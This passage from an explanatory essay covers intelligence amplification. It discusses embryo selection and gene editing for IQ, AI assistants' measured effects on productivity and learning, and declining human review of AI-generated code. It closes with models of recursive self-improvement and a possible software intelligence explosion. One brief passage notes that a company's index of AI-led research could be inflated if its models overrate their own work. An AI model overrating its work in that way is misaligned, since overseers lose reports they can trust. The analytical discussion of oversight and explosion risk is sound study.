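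Such opinions have limited effect, because a couple can get IQ predictions without the clinic's help. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* describes how customers could have one company test their embryos for health risks and then send the raw data to Nucleus, which would predict IQ and other traits. The companies also criticise each other. Herasight, which advertises a gain of 6 to 9 IQ points from using its own predictor, has called Nucleus's predictions misleading and unreliable. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026) shows that Nucleus was still offering intelligence predictions in December 2026.

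### What else the score might select

A variant that raises intelligence may also have other effects. The researchers who tested their company's score looked for such side effects in about 5,700 American children. Across 20 psychological traits, children with higher scores mostly had better results, such as fewer symptoms of ADHD, and they did not have more autistic traits. Among British siblings, those with higher scores reported better health but not greater happiness. Comparisons of this size could easily miss a rare harm. There were only 461 cases of Alzheimer's disease among the siblings, most of whom were still too young to have developed it.

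Researchers can separate the effect of a child's own variants from the effect associated with the same variants in the parents. In a 2022 study of UK Biobank, Young and colleagues found a correlation of −0.59 between these two effects for cognitive ability. Variants that seemed to help when a child had them tended to look harmful when only the parents did. The Infinitesimal suggests that some unidentified bias distorts the estimates, possibly in ways that would affect later generations, and doesn't conclude that genes really work in opposite directions.

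Comparing siblings answers part of this objection. All children in a family share any effects of their parents' variants, so the comparison still measures roughly how much an embryo's own DNA matters. It cannot show that the gain from selection would carry over unchanged to grandchildren.

The evolutionary optimality challenge is a minor problem for embryo selection, because every candidate embryo is an ordinary mixture of its parents' genes. It becomes more serious when people try to go beyond what one couple could produce.

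### More rounds, more eggs or direct editing

Shulman and Bostrom described a way to fit many generations of selection into the laboratory, called iterated embryo selection. A laboratory would:

1. score a batch of embryos and choose the best;
2. grow stem cells from them;
3. turn the stem cells into eggs and sperm;
4. combine these to make new embryos, and begin again.

Embryo selection could be repeated by growing eggs and sperm from the stem cells of selected embryos and combining them to make new embryos. Each round might take months, whereas a human generation takes decades, and an embryo from the last round would be placed in the womb. "Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement" (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) estimated that selecting the best of ten embryos would gain about 11.5 IQ points in one round, up to 65 in five and up to 130 in ten.

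The larger numbers are best read as a sign that selection would not soon run out of genetic variation, since an IQ of 230 has no clear meaning on a scale that only ranks people. The estimates assume a much better genetic score than today's. With a squared correlation of 0.19, the first round gains about 7 points. Later rounds would probably gain less, because each round reshuffles the DNA and weakens the correlation between the neutral markers in the score and the nearby variants that affect intelligence. To avoid inbreeding, the laboratory would need to start with embryos from several unrelated couples, so the final child would have many genetic grandparents and no parents in the usual sense.

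Repeated selection can change farm animals greatly, and it can also harm them. Modern meat chickens grow to about four times the weight of a 1957 breed by eight weeks of age, and many have weak legs and hearts. Breeders notice such problems within a season, but if embryo selection caused a problem in middle age, it would take half a century to appear.

The method depends on making human eggs and sperm from other cells. Japanese researchers produced healthy mice from laboratory-made eggs in 2016. Work with human cells is much less advanced. In 2025, Shoukhrat Mitalipov's group at Oregon Health & Science University put the nuclei of skin cells into donor eggs and induced them to discard half their chromosomes. About 9 per cent of the fertilised eggs developed for about six days, but the chromosomes had separated at random, so the embryos were unfit for use. No group has reported a human birth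 from eggs or sperm made from other cells.

Laboratory-made eggs would help even with a single round of selection, because a couple could have a hundred embryos without taking a hundred eggs from the woman's ovaries. A clinic would still have to test every embryo, and choosing from a hundred instead of ten adds only 4 or 5 IQ points.

Gene editing would let a laboratory write the desired variants into an embryo instead of relying on chance to combine them. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, Peter Visscher and colleagues calculated that editing about ten well-chosen variants could reduce the risk of some common diseases several-fold. Intelligence is a less promising target because the known common variants that affect it have such small effects. If each edit added 0.2 points, a gain of 15 points would take 75 edits. If each edit also had a 1 per cent chance of doing serious damage, more than half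 of the edited embryos would be seriously damaged.

Editing embryos requires more knowledge than selecting them. A variant that merely sits near one affecting the brain is good enough for ranking embryos, but changing it would achieve nothing. Scientists would therefore have to find out which variants themselves affect the brain, and what else each one does. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who announced the first edited babies in 2018 and later went to prison for three years, had tried to disable a gene called *CCR5* to protect them from HIV. People who naturally lack a working copy are resistant to most strains of HIV, but they are more likely to become seriously ill from West Nile virus. Some companies have since started work on safer embryo editing, with the stated aim of preventing disease.

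### Many more high scorers, in a small group

If selection raised IQ by 7 points on average, its largest proportional effect would be at the top of the scale. About 0.135 per cent of people score above 145. In a group with an average of 107, 0.565 per cent would, or about four times as many. Scores would also vary slightly less after selection, because each family would implant its top-ranked embryo, and this lowers the ratio to about 3.4.

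The Infinitesimal warns about similar arithmetic in medicine. Selecting among ten embryos can appear to cut the risk of severe obesity by nearly half while lowering each child's body mass index by only about a point, because many people are just above the cut-off. Similarly, moving from an IQ of 140 to 147 does not make anyone a genius. The extra people above 145 matter for invention only if a few points at that level help a person solve problems that others cannot.

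A little evidence suggests that the points would be useful in ordinary life. British siblings who were one standard deviation higher than their brothers or sisters on the company's polygenic score had, on average, 0.15 standard deviations more education and 0.10 standard deviations more family income. The best of ten embryos is about 1.1 standard deviations above average on the score, so a family could expect roughly these benefits. The associations also seem to be due to general ability, whereas schooling seems to build particular skills. It is unknown whether the higher-scoring siblings invented more.

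A country's gain would depend on how many parents took part. In a survey of Americans published in *Science* in 2023, Michelle Meyer and colleagues asked people to imagine that they were already having IVF and could screen their embryos for free to raise a child's chance of getting into a top college from 3 to 5 per cent. About 38 per cent said they were more likely than not to do so, while 68 per cent said the same of a course to prepare the child for college entrance tests. People do not always do what they say they would in a survey, and a real screening service costs thousands of dollars.

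IVF accounts for 2 to 3 per cent of American births. If 38 per cent of those parents selected for intelligence, about 1 per cent of all children born, or some 36,000 a year, would come from selected embryos. Even if every couple had ten embryos and no transfers failed, the national average IQ would rise by 0.07 points, as much as the Flynn effect, at its usual pace, raised it in three months. If selection made children 3.4 times as likely to score above 145, the number born each year who go on to do so would rise by 2.4 per cent, from about 4,860 to about 4,980.

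Suppose, generously, that research effort rises in proportion. With Bloom and colleagues' figures for the US economy, 2.4 per cent more research effort raises the level of technology by about 0.8 per cent in the long run, and each later level arrives nearly seven months earlier. A pill that made every scientist 2.4 per cent better would have a similar effect, but it would work at once. A child conceived in 2027 will not start a research career until about 2053. Older colleagues will retire over the following 40 years, so the full effect would arrive in the 2090s.

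Universal use of embryo selection would change the size of the effect but not the delay. Better technology wouldn't shorten the delay much either, because a child from ten rounds of iterated selection would still need to grow up and learn a subject. This is a particular problem for people who hope to use these methods before anyone builds superintelligent AI.

The gains could build on each other, because cleverer researchers might develop better genetic scores and the selected children could select again when they had children. A second round would add about as much as the first if both parents came from selected families. But at 7 IQ points every 25 years, those families would gain 2.8 points a decade, a rate that whole populations matched in the twentieth century without embryo selection.

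## AI assistants and the people who use them

AI assistants can help researchers now, whereas a child chosen as an embryo today will not start a research career until the 2050s. Most assistants run on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to write, explain and program on request. Assistants help users without changing their brains, so they are a form of intelligence amplification. People first argued for such tools more than sixty years ago.

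### Licklider's partnership and Engelbart's system

In 1957 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider kept a record of how he spent his working hours. In a passage that Techopedia quotes, he reported that he spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. He would spend hours converting results from different experiments into a comparable form, then need only seconds to see what he wanted to know. He also noticed that he chose problems largely by how much clerical work they would take.

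In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) proposed a remedy in which people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, and computers would do the routine work in between. He also wanted computers to help people work out what the problem was, and to respond fast enough to keep up with their thinking. At the time, someone might describe a problem one day, spend the next with a programmer, and wait until the following week for a calculation that took 47 seconds.

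Two years later Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, set out a broader framework in *Augmenting Human Intellect*. He argued that language, artefacts, methods and training already augment everyone who works effectively, and that these four form a single system with the person. A change in one part can therefore make changes to other parts worthwhile.

Douglas Engelbart imagined a typewriter that could copy any earlier passage when the writer ran a stylus over it. Faster copying is a small gain, but a writer who can rearrange drafts easily can put thoughts down in any order, follow a more complicated argument, and keep files that used to be too much trouble. He also tied a pencil to a brick to show the opposite effect. People who had only such pencils would write less and would probably organise their thinking differently.

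In *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, Engelbart (1963) aimed to help people solve problems that had previously defeated them, as well as to save them time. If he was right that people, their tools and their working methods form a single system, a trial that gives people a new tool for an afternoon will miss much of the benefit, because they will not yet have reorganised their work around it.

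### Tools that help to build better tools

Engelbart wanted his researchers to be the first users of whatever they built, because better tools would make them better at building tools. He called this strategy bootstrapping.

Whether development speeds up depends on how quickly the work gets harder. Suppose the first version takes a year and every version makes the team 10 per cent faster. If each version needs the same amount of work, the tenth takes only about five months. If each needs 10 per cent more work than the last, every version still takes a year. In the formula for research productivity, $\phi$ represents this same balance between better tools and harder problems.

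In December 1968 Engelbart demonstrated his team's system to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. Over 90 minutes he edited text on a screen with a mouse, followed links between documents, and shared a screen with a colleague some 30 miles away, who appeared by video. His team also used the system to write and organise its own software.

The demonstration showed that people could work this way, but it did not measure whether they solved harder problems or whether the time between versions got shorter. The laboratory lost its funding in the 1970s, and several of its members moved to Xerox. Computer companies later sold the mouse and windows to the public, but they left out the five-key pad for the other hand, which took practice to use, and most of the methods and training that Engelbart considered essential.

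### Twice as many changes to the code

Programming is the best place to test today's AI assistants because programmers record almost everything they do. They usually propose changes to software in a pull request, a set of changes that colleagues can review before merging it into the main code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 average of 21.2.

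Part of the rise may have had other causes. When He et al. compared developers with their coworkers in the same month, they attributed a factor of about 1.46 to AI. The gain was only about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI and grew with use, much as Engelbart would have expected. However, productive people may simply use AI more. Two stricter methods gave an average gain of only 14 to 18 per cent, with weak statistical support, though they can miss a gain that builds up over time.

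The developers do not seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Quality did not suddenly drop either. Developers did not reverse earlier changes more often, and the share of pull requests they merged fell only from 91 to 85 per cent. However, these short-term measures would not reveal code that is slowly becoming harder to maintain.

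Output rose by 44 per cent in projects the company had started since 2022, but by only 12 per cent in older ones, and that smaller rise could be due to chance.

Human reviewers could not keep up with the 3.1-fold increase in pull requests, because their own number grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a reviewer's written comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Automated reviewers took over much of the work, and their coverage rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The company had an unlimited AI budget and many new projects, so He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound on what a typical firm would gain.

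### From code to software that people use

Much of the gain from AI coding tools disappears before software is released. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, and compared those who had started using AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. With every kind of tool combined, commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 180 per cent, the number of projects per developer by 50 per cent, and releases of finished versions by 30 per cent.

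The separate tools show the same decline. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, while an agent can write and edit whole files.

| Stage | Gain from autocomplete | Further gain from agents working alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
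| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. People have to choose, test and review the code before it becomes a product, and more code is a poor substitute for that effort. With the values that best fit the autocomplete results, the model amounts to

$$Y = \left(0.75\,X^{-3} + 0.25\right)^{-1/3},$$

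where $X$ is what arrives from the previous stage, $Y$ is what leaves the current one, and both equal 1 before AI. Human effort stays the same. If $X$ becomes infinite, $Y$ rises only to about 1.59. After five such stages, unlimited code would raise releases by less than 10 per cent.

Agents did better than that, which suggests they also help with some later stages. The bottleneck can therefore move as the tools improve. Demirer and colleagues describe the model as highly stylised, but it shows why a huge increase in code can come with a modest increase in software.

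Developers were adding 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month to Apple's App Store before AI agents spread in 2025, and about 100,000 a month by April 2026, but total use of new apps did not rise. Each month's new apps together received no more ratings in their first three months than before, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79 to 86 per cent. Downloads of new Android apps were also flat, and downloads of new Chrome extensions continued to fall.

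The extra apps may be poor, or good apps may be hard to find among so many. Demirer and colleagues could not tell which. They also had no data on software that companies write for their own use. This category would include a tool built for one laboratory's experiments, which can be valuable even if only one scientist uses it.

Estimates of the total effect differ widely. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI was writing 29 per cent of new Python functions in the United States but had raised code contributions by only 3.6 per cent.

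### Saving time on the wrong work

People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. According to the programmer Simon Willison, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers working on their own open-source projects. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, but the developers believed it had made them faster, overestimating its effect by about 40 percentage points.

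That result is out of date. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers needed 18 per cent less time with AI, and 47 new recruits needed 4 per cent less, although neither difference was statistically distinguishable from zero. The true gain was probably larger, because the keenest users stayed away rather than do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

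Even an accurate measure of speed can mislead, because people change which tasks they do when some become faster (METR, 2026). Suppose an engineer writes four documents and four pull requests in an eight-hour day. AI halves the time for a pull request, so she now writes eight. Her old day's work would take six hours with AI, a speed gain of 33 per cent. Her new day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI, a speed gain of 50 per cent. The gain in value lies between the two, depending on how much the extra pull requests are worth.

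If pull requests became five times faster, the range could widen from 67 to 200 per cent. The top figure then includes much work that nobody would have bothered with at the old speed, such as an elaborate chart that adds little to a project.

METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including researchers and engineers, how much AI had increased their speed and the value of their work. The median answer was that AI made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording. Even the value estimates may be too high, since METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier misjudgements, reported the smallest gains. METR also looked at seven people who claimed gains of tenfold or more. It could see the finished work of two, and concluded that both had exaggerated.

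Other methods have their own biases. METR (2026) estimated from transcripts of seven of its technical staff that a coding agent gave time savings of a factor of 1.5 to 13 on the tasks they gave it, and treated this as a soft upper bound. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, inferred from the volume of code at the AI company Anthropic that agents had more than doubled what its researchers produce, but some of his colleagues disagree.

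If assistants raised every researcher's output by 40 per cent, the low end of METR's survey, Bloom and colleagues' figures imply that the US economy would reach each later level of technology almost eight years sooner. Unlike Bostrom's pill, assistants also improve from year to year. But the calculation assumes that chemists would gain as much as programmers, and that none of the gain would be lost in the stages between a faster draft and a working invention.

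### When a pair beats its better half

An AI assistant might improve most people's answers without improving on the best answer that either the person or the AI could give alone. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and two colleagues at MIT pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the pairs did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two partners working alone. Pairs did better than the stronger partner alone when that partner was the person, and worse when it was the AI. The experiments came from 2020 to mid-2023, so most tested systems much weaker than today's.

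The pattern makes sense if the person has the last word. Suppose the AI is right with probability $q$. The person wrongly overrules a share $a$ of its right answers, and corrects a share $b$ of its wrong ones. The pair beats the AI alone only if

$$(1-q)\,b > q\,a.$$

When an AI is right nine times in ten, a person checking its answers improves accuracy only if they are more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. When the AI is right 99 times in 100, they have to be more than 99 times as likely. A person who helps at first can therefore start to reduce accuracy as the AI improves, even if their own judgment gets no worse.

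Newer tests suggest that people also lose information while talking to an assistant. In *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues reported a trial in which 1,298 members of the British public had to decide what was wrong in invented medical cases. Given the full description, the language models identified a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35 per cent, no better than people without them. Many left out symptoms or failed to pick the right suggestion from several. The models dated from 2024, and a newer one might ask better questions.

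Expertise also seems to matter after the planning stage. The publisher O'Reilly describes a Harvard Business School study of 78 workers who used AI for tasks outside their field. Their ideas were as good as the experts', but those furthest from the field did 13 per cent worse when carrying out the work.

### What people learn when the assistant does the work

None of these gains requires the user to become more able, and some ways of using AI make learning worse. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published a trial in 2025 with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. During mathematics practice, some students could use an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some could use a version that teachers had set up to give hints, and the rest had only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent, and the version that gave hints raised them by 127 per cent.

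Then the students took an exam without AI. Those who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without AI. Many of them had just asked the chatbot for answers. The students with the tutor did about as well as those without AI, so although they had done much better in practice, they had learned little extra from it.

Adults show a similar pattern. In early 2026 Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin reported an experiment in which 52 mostly junior software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent on a test afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those without. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. The group with the assistant was not significantly faster. Within that group, people who asked the assistant to explain things scored well, while those who left the coding to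 it scored worst.

Using AI may weaken the abilities of skilled people too. A 2025 study of four Polish clinics compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after the clinics introduced a system that points out possible growths. The doctors' detection rate fell from 28 to 22 per cent. The study was not randomised, and the doctors were busier afterwards, so AI may not fully explain the drop.

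A well-designed AI tutor can help students learn much more. In a 2025 trial at Harvard, Greg Kestin and colleagues gave 194 physics students a lesson either in an active class or at home with an AI tutor that took them through the material one step at a time. The students with the tutor learned about twice as much in less time. They took the test right after the lesson, so the results do not show how much they remembered later.

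Engelbart might have objected that an exam without the tool measures the wrong thing. In his framework, ability belongs to the person and the tools together, and few people mind that calculators have made long division rare. This is a good answer when the tool is reliable and always available, but a weaker one when the user needs the lost skill to judge the tool's output. An engineer who can no longer find errors in code cannot review an agent's work, and software companies are already short of reviewers.

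The evidence therefore supports distinguishing uses of an assistant by what the person still does, since the same program can amplify a scientist's thinking or replace part of it. An assistant amplifies that thinking when it explains a method or converts data so that the scientist can see a pattern. If the scientist passes on its answer without judging it, the assistant has replaced part of the scientist's thinking, even if the scientist's name is on the result.

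### The shrinking human share

Licklider gave people the task of judging results, a task they are now handing over. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. For pull requests from people running fleets of agents, the share fell below 30 per cent. These people's pull requests were already reviewed less often in early 2024, at about 50 per cent, and in projects active throughout, the share fell only to about 40 per cent.

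People review less partly because more agents produce more output, and people can't read any faster. Reviewing less may also be reasonable, since a human check adds less as the system becomes more accurate, as the inequality above shows, and tests or formal proofs can sometimes replace it. The danger is that people stop checking because they are busy, before they know whether the system is accurate enough.

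Licklider expected the partnership between people and computers to be temporary. He cited an estimate that by 1980 machines might do much of the thinking on military problems without people. That left perhaps 15 years to use the partnership, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. In chess, the partnership lasted about a decade. In 2005, two amateurs with ordinary computers won a tournament open to any combination of people and machines, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner rarely improves on their moves.

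Unlike in chess, where the goal is fixed, someone in research has to decide which questions are worth asking. AI already affects that choice. Qianyue Hao and colleagues analysed 41 million natural science papers in a 2026 *Nature* study. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI-assisted research covered a range of topics about 5 per cent narrower, and the papers that built on it cited one another less often.

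Ambitious scientists may be more likely to take up AI, so AI may not have caused their success. Most of the papers also used specialised machine learning rather than chat assistants. The study attributes the narrowing to AI working best where data are already plentiful, which draws researchers towards established problems. Licklider chose his problems by how much clerical work they needed. Researchers now have less clerical work to do, but they may be choosing problems by how well AI can handle them.

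## AI systems that do AI research

AI systems can do part of the research that produces better AI systems, whereas a chess program cannot write better chess programs, even if it no longer needs a human partner to play well. If each new AI system helps to produce the next, the process is called recursive self-improvement. If that process speeds up instead of dying away, it is called an intelligence explosion. Embryo selection could also feed back on itself, but only once a generation, whereas AI companies release new models every few months.

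### Good's argument and its missing step

The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, set out the argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, and reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
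3. Those machines could design better ones still.
4. So there would be an intelligence explosion, and machines would leave human intelligence far behind.

Improvements can go on forever and still add up to very little, so the explosion need not follow, although Good thought it "unquestionably" would. If the second machine is 10 per cent better than the first, the third 5 per cent better than the second, the fourth 2.5 per cent better than the third, and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent. Equal gains are not enough either if they keep taking longer. If every step brings 10 per cent but takes twice as long as the step before, and the first takes a year, the tenth takes 512 years. Step 4 therefore needs evidence that each gain in ability leads to another that is at least as large and comes at least as quickly.

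In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers proposed that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. His example was Alan Turing, who he said was only somewhat better at design than an average person but designed a computer, while the average person would have designed nothing important.

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, rejects Chalmers's example of Turing. Thorstad argues that Turing worked when computing was new and easy discoveries were plentiful, so his success is poor evidence about later rounds of improvement. He also argues that Chalmers conflates intelligence with design ability. He suggests that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much less able to design a computer.

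Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) offers a more detailed version, in which the rate of AI progress equals design effort, weighted by quality, divided by the difficulty of further improvement. An explosion needs high effort and low difficulty for a long time. Thorstad accepts that AI could improve in many of the ways Bostrom suggests, such as training on much more data, but sees no reason to think they would keep difficulty low for long enough.

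### When the software is the researcher

The knowledge production function from the section on chips turns this disagreement into a number. It makes the growth rate, $g$, proportional to $S^{\lambda} A^{-(1-\phi)}$, where $A$ is now the quality of AI software and $S$ is the research effort that goes into improving it. Let a doubling of $A$ mean that the same computers can do the work of twice as many AI researchers. Once AI does all the research, $S$ rises in proportion to $A$, and the formula becomes

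$$g \propto A^{\lambda-(1-\phi)}.$$

Growth therefore speeds up as the software improves if $\lambda$ is larger than $1-\phi$, or

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{1-\phi} > 1.$$

$r$ is the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort behind it doubles. Since $1-\phi = \lambda/r$, each doubling of quality multiplies the growth rate by $2^{\lambda(1-1/r)}$. The table is based on the assumptions that $\lambda$ is 0.6, which allows for researchers duplicating some of each other's work, and that the first doubling takes three months.

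| $r$ | Change in growth rate per doubling | Time for ten doublings | Growth rate after ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 7% faster | 22 months | Twice the initial rate |
| 1.0 | None | 30 months | The initial rate |
| 0.8 | 10% slower | 50 months | About a third of the initial rate |

At $r = 1.2$ each doubling takes less time than the last, and the formula gives infinite quality after about 45 months. Real software cannot be infinitely good, so $r$ would have to fall at some point. Early on, the threshold matters less than the word "explosion" suggests. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better, and even at $r = 0.8$ that takes only a little over four years.

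The same ratio, which measures returns to research, is about 5 for chips and 0.32 for the US economy, according to Bloom and colleagues' figures. Progress in chips never became explosive, because a chip with twice as many transistors does not do the work of twice as many chip designers. Explosive progress requires both high returns to research and a product that does the research.

### Estimates of r

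Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that AI able to do all AI research could plausibly cause a software-driven explosion, based on estimates of $r$ from the history of AI software. Davidson and Thomas Houlden extended the work in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They started from image recognition, where the data are best, and made five adjustments:

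| Step | $r$ afterwards |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in image recognition doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers | 1.4 |
| Better training makes AI systems more able as well as cheaper to run | 2.8 |
| Software also improves after the initial training, for example through fine-tuning | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| Researchers would no longer get bigger computers, which open up new easy gains | 1.7 |
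| Some of the easy improvements will be gone by 2030 | 1.2 |

Several of these steps are educated guesses, and the result is so close to 1 that changing a single step can move it below 1. Without the adjustment for improvements after training, for example, the result is about 0.8. Davidson and Houlden therefore used a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They estimate a 60 per cent chance that progress will speed up after full automation, which is roughly the share of that range above 1 on a logarithmic scale.

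Other estimates are just as inconclusive. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) looked at image recognition, language models and systems that learn by trial and error, and their estimates fell both above and below 1. They also warned that the data on research inputs and outputs are very imperfect. Erdil and colleagues' best estimate for the chess program Stockfish was about 0.8.

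A burst of progress is possible even with a value below 1. Davidson and Houlden imagined AI that replaces every researcher with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They guessed that this would make software progress about eight times faster, before any feedback. In their simulations, the chance of fitting more than three years of recent AI progress into one year was about 60 per cent, and the chance for more than ten years was about 20 per cent. The initial jump comes from a one-time increase in research effort, as with Bostrom's pill, but the increase is 900-fold instead of 1 per cent.

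### Longer tasks and a larger share of the work

METR's best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon. METR gives a model software and research tasks, estimates how long each takes a skilled person, and fits a curve of the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{k}},$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs and $k$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is $h$, the length at which the model succeeds half the time.

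METR's January 2026 table lists horizons of 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, though METR later found that its method had overstated recent values by up to 20 per cent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that the horizon of the best models has doubled every four to seven months.

In May 2026, METR's chart put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more on this measure, but METR warned that measurements beyond 16 hours are unreliable with its tasks. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails about as often as it completes. It has few that are long enough, so a handful of results can move the estimate by many hours.

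Even a perfect measurement of horizons would not show that AI is improving AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading companies were doubling or tripling their staff each year, and that the world's stock of AI chips was growing 3.3-fold. That much extra effort would have lengthened horizons whether or not AI did any of the research.

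Outsiders' direct evidence comes mostly from what the companies choose to publish. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and in a company survey they estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. These figures show that AI has become a large part of the work, but lines of code and computing time are inputs to research. Demirer and colleagues found that, for ordinary software, a huge rise in code can lead to a modest rise in finished products.

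Anthropic has also tried to measure judgment by comparing Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from half the time for the company's 2025 models.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share had risen from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the index would be too high if the models overrated their work. The company had not found a sustained doubling of its pace of progress. Claude can lead a quarter of the work without making research much faster if people still have to supervise it, or if the remaining three-quarters takes as long as before.

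OpenAI said the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that a person had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

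In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues reported an independent test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to establish how often agents fail, and the judges may have been hard to impress because they had answered the same questions themselves. But the result fits the companies' own accounts, in which AI does a growing share of the work while people choose the problems and judge the answers.

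### Whether the loop already sustains itself

AI can speed up AI research without starting an explosion, just as Engelbart's tools could help his team without making each version arrive sooner. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that speeds up even when the number of people and the amount of computing power stay fixed. It requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1:

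- **The return to research.** This is $r$, which they estimate by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Both roughly tripled each year, so the value is about 1.
- **The effect of better software on AI ability.** They measure ability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. A tenfold improvement in software adds about 15 points, which puts this term at 6.5.
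- **The effect of AI ability on research.** This is the extra research effort that comes from each additional point on the index, and they found almost no direct evidence about it.

The last quantity must therefore exceed about $1/6.5$, or 15 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

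Cunningham and colleagues then roughly estimated the actual effect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, did not clearly benefit engineers, and Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If Anthropic's engineers had become four times as productive over those 16 points, each point would have added about 9 per cent to their productivity. The engineers probably overestimated the gain. Technical workers reported to METR a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in value, which would be only 2 to 4 per cent a point.

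On these figures, the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. The margin is less secure than it looks, because 9 per cent is an average over more than a year. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last eight points, each of those points would have added 19 per cent. The result also depends heavily on how fast software improves. In one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still tripled, this would double the return to research and lower the threshold to about 7 per cent. However, research effort may now be growing faster too, because OpenAI's agents use so much more computing power, and that would raise the threshold again.

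Tadepalli asks whether past trends, if they continued, would eventually produce an explosion. He objects to formulas that simply add up researchers, because they imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In his model, AI can improve either by becoming able to do a larger share of research tasks or by doing the same tasks with less computing power.

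Making AI cheaper to run is not enough on its own, and neither is making it able to do more tasks. If AI only gets cheaper to run, the tasks it cannot do limit research output. With the values in Tadepalli's model, unlimited AI labour on half of the tasks raises output at most about sixfold, because people must still do the other half, even though they can concentrate on it. If AI only becomes able to do more tasks, the same computers have to cover more work, and the total supply of AI labour does not grow.

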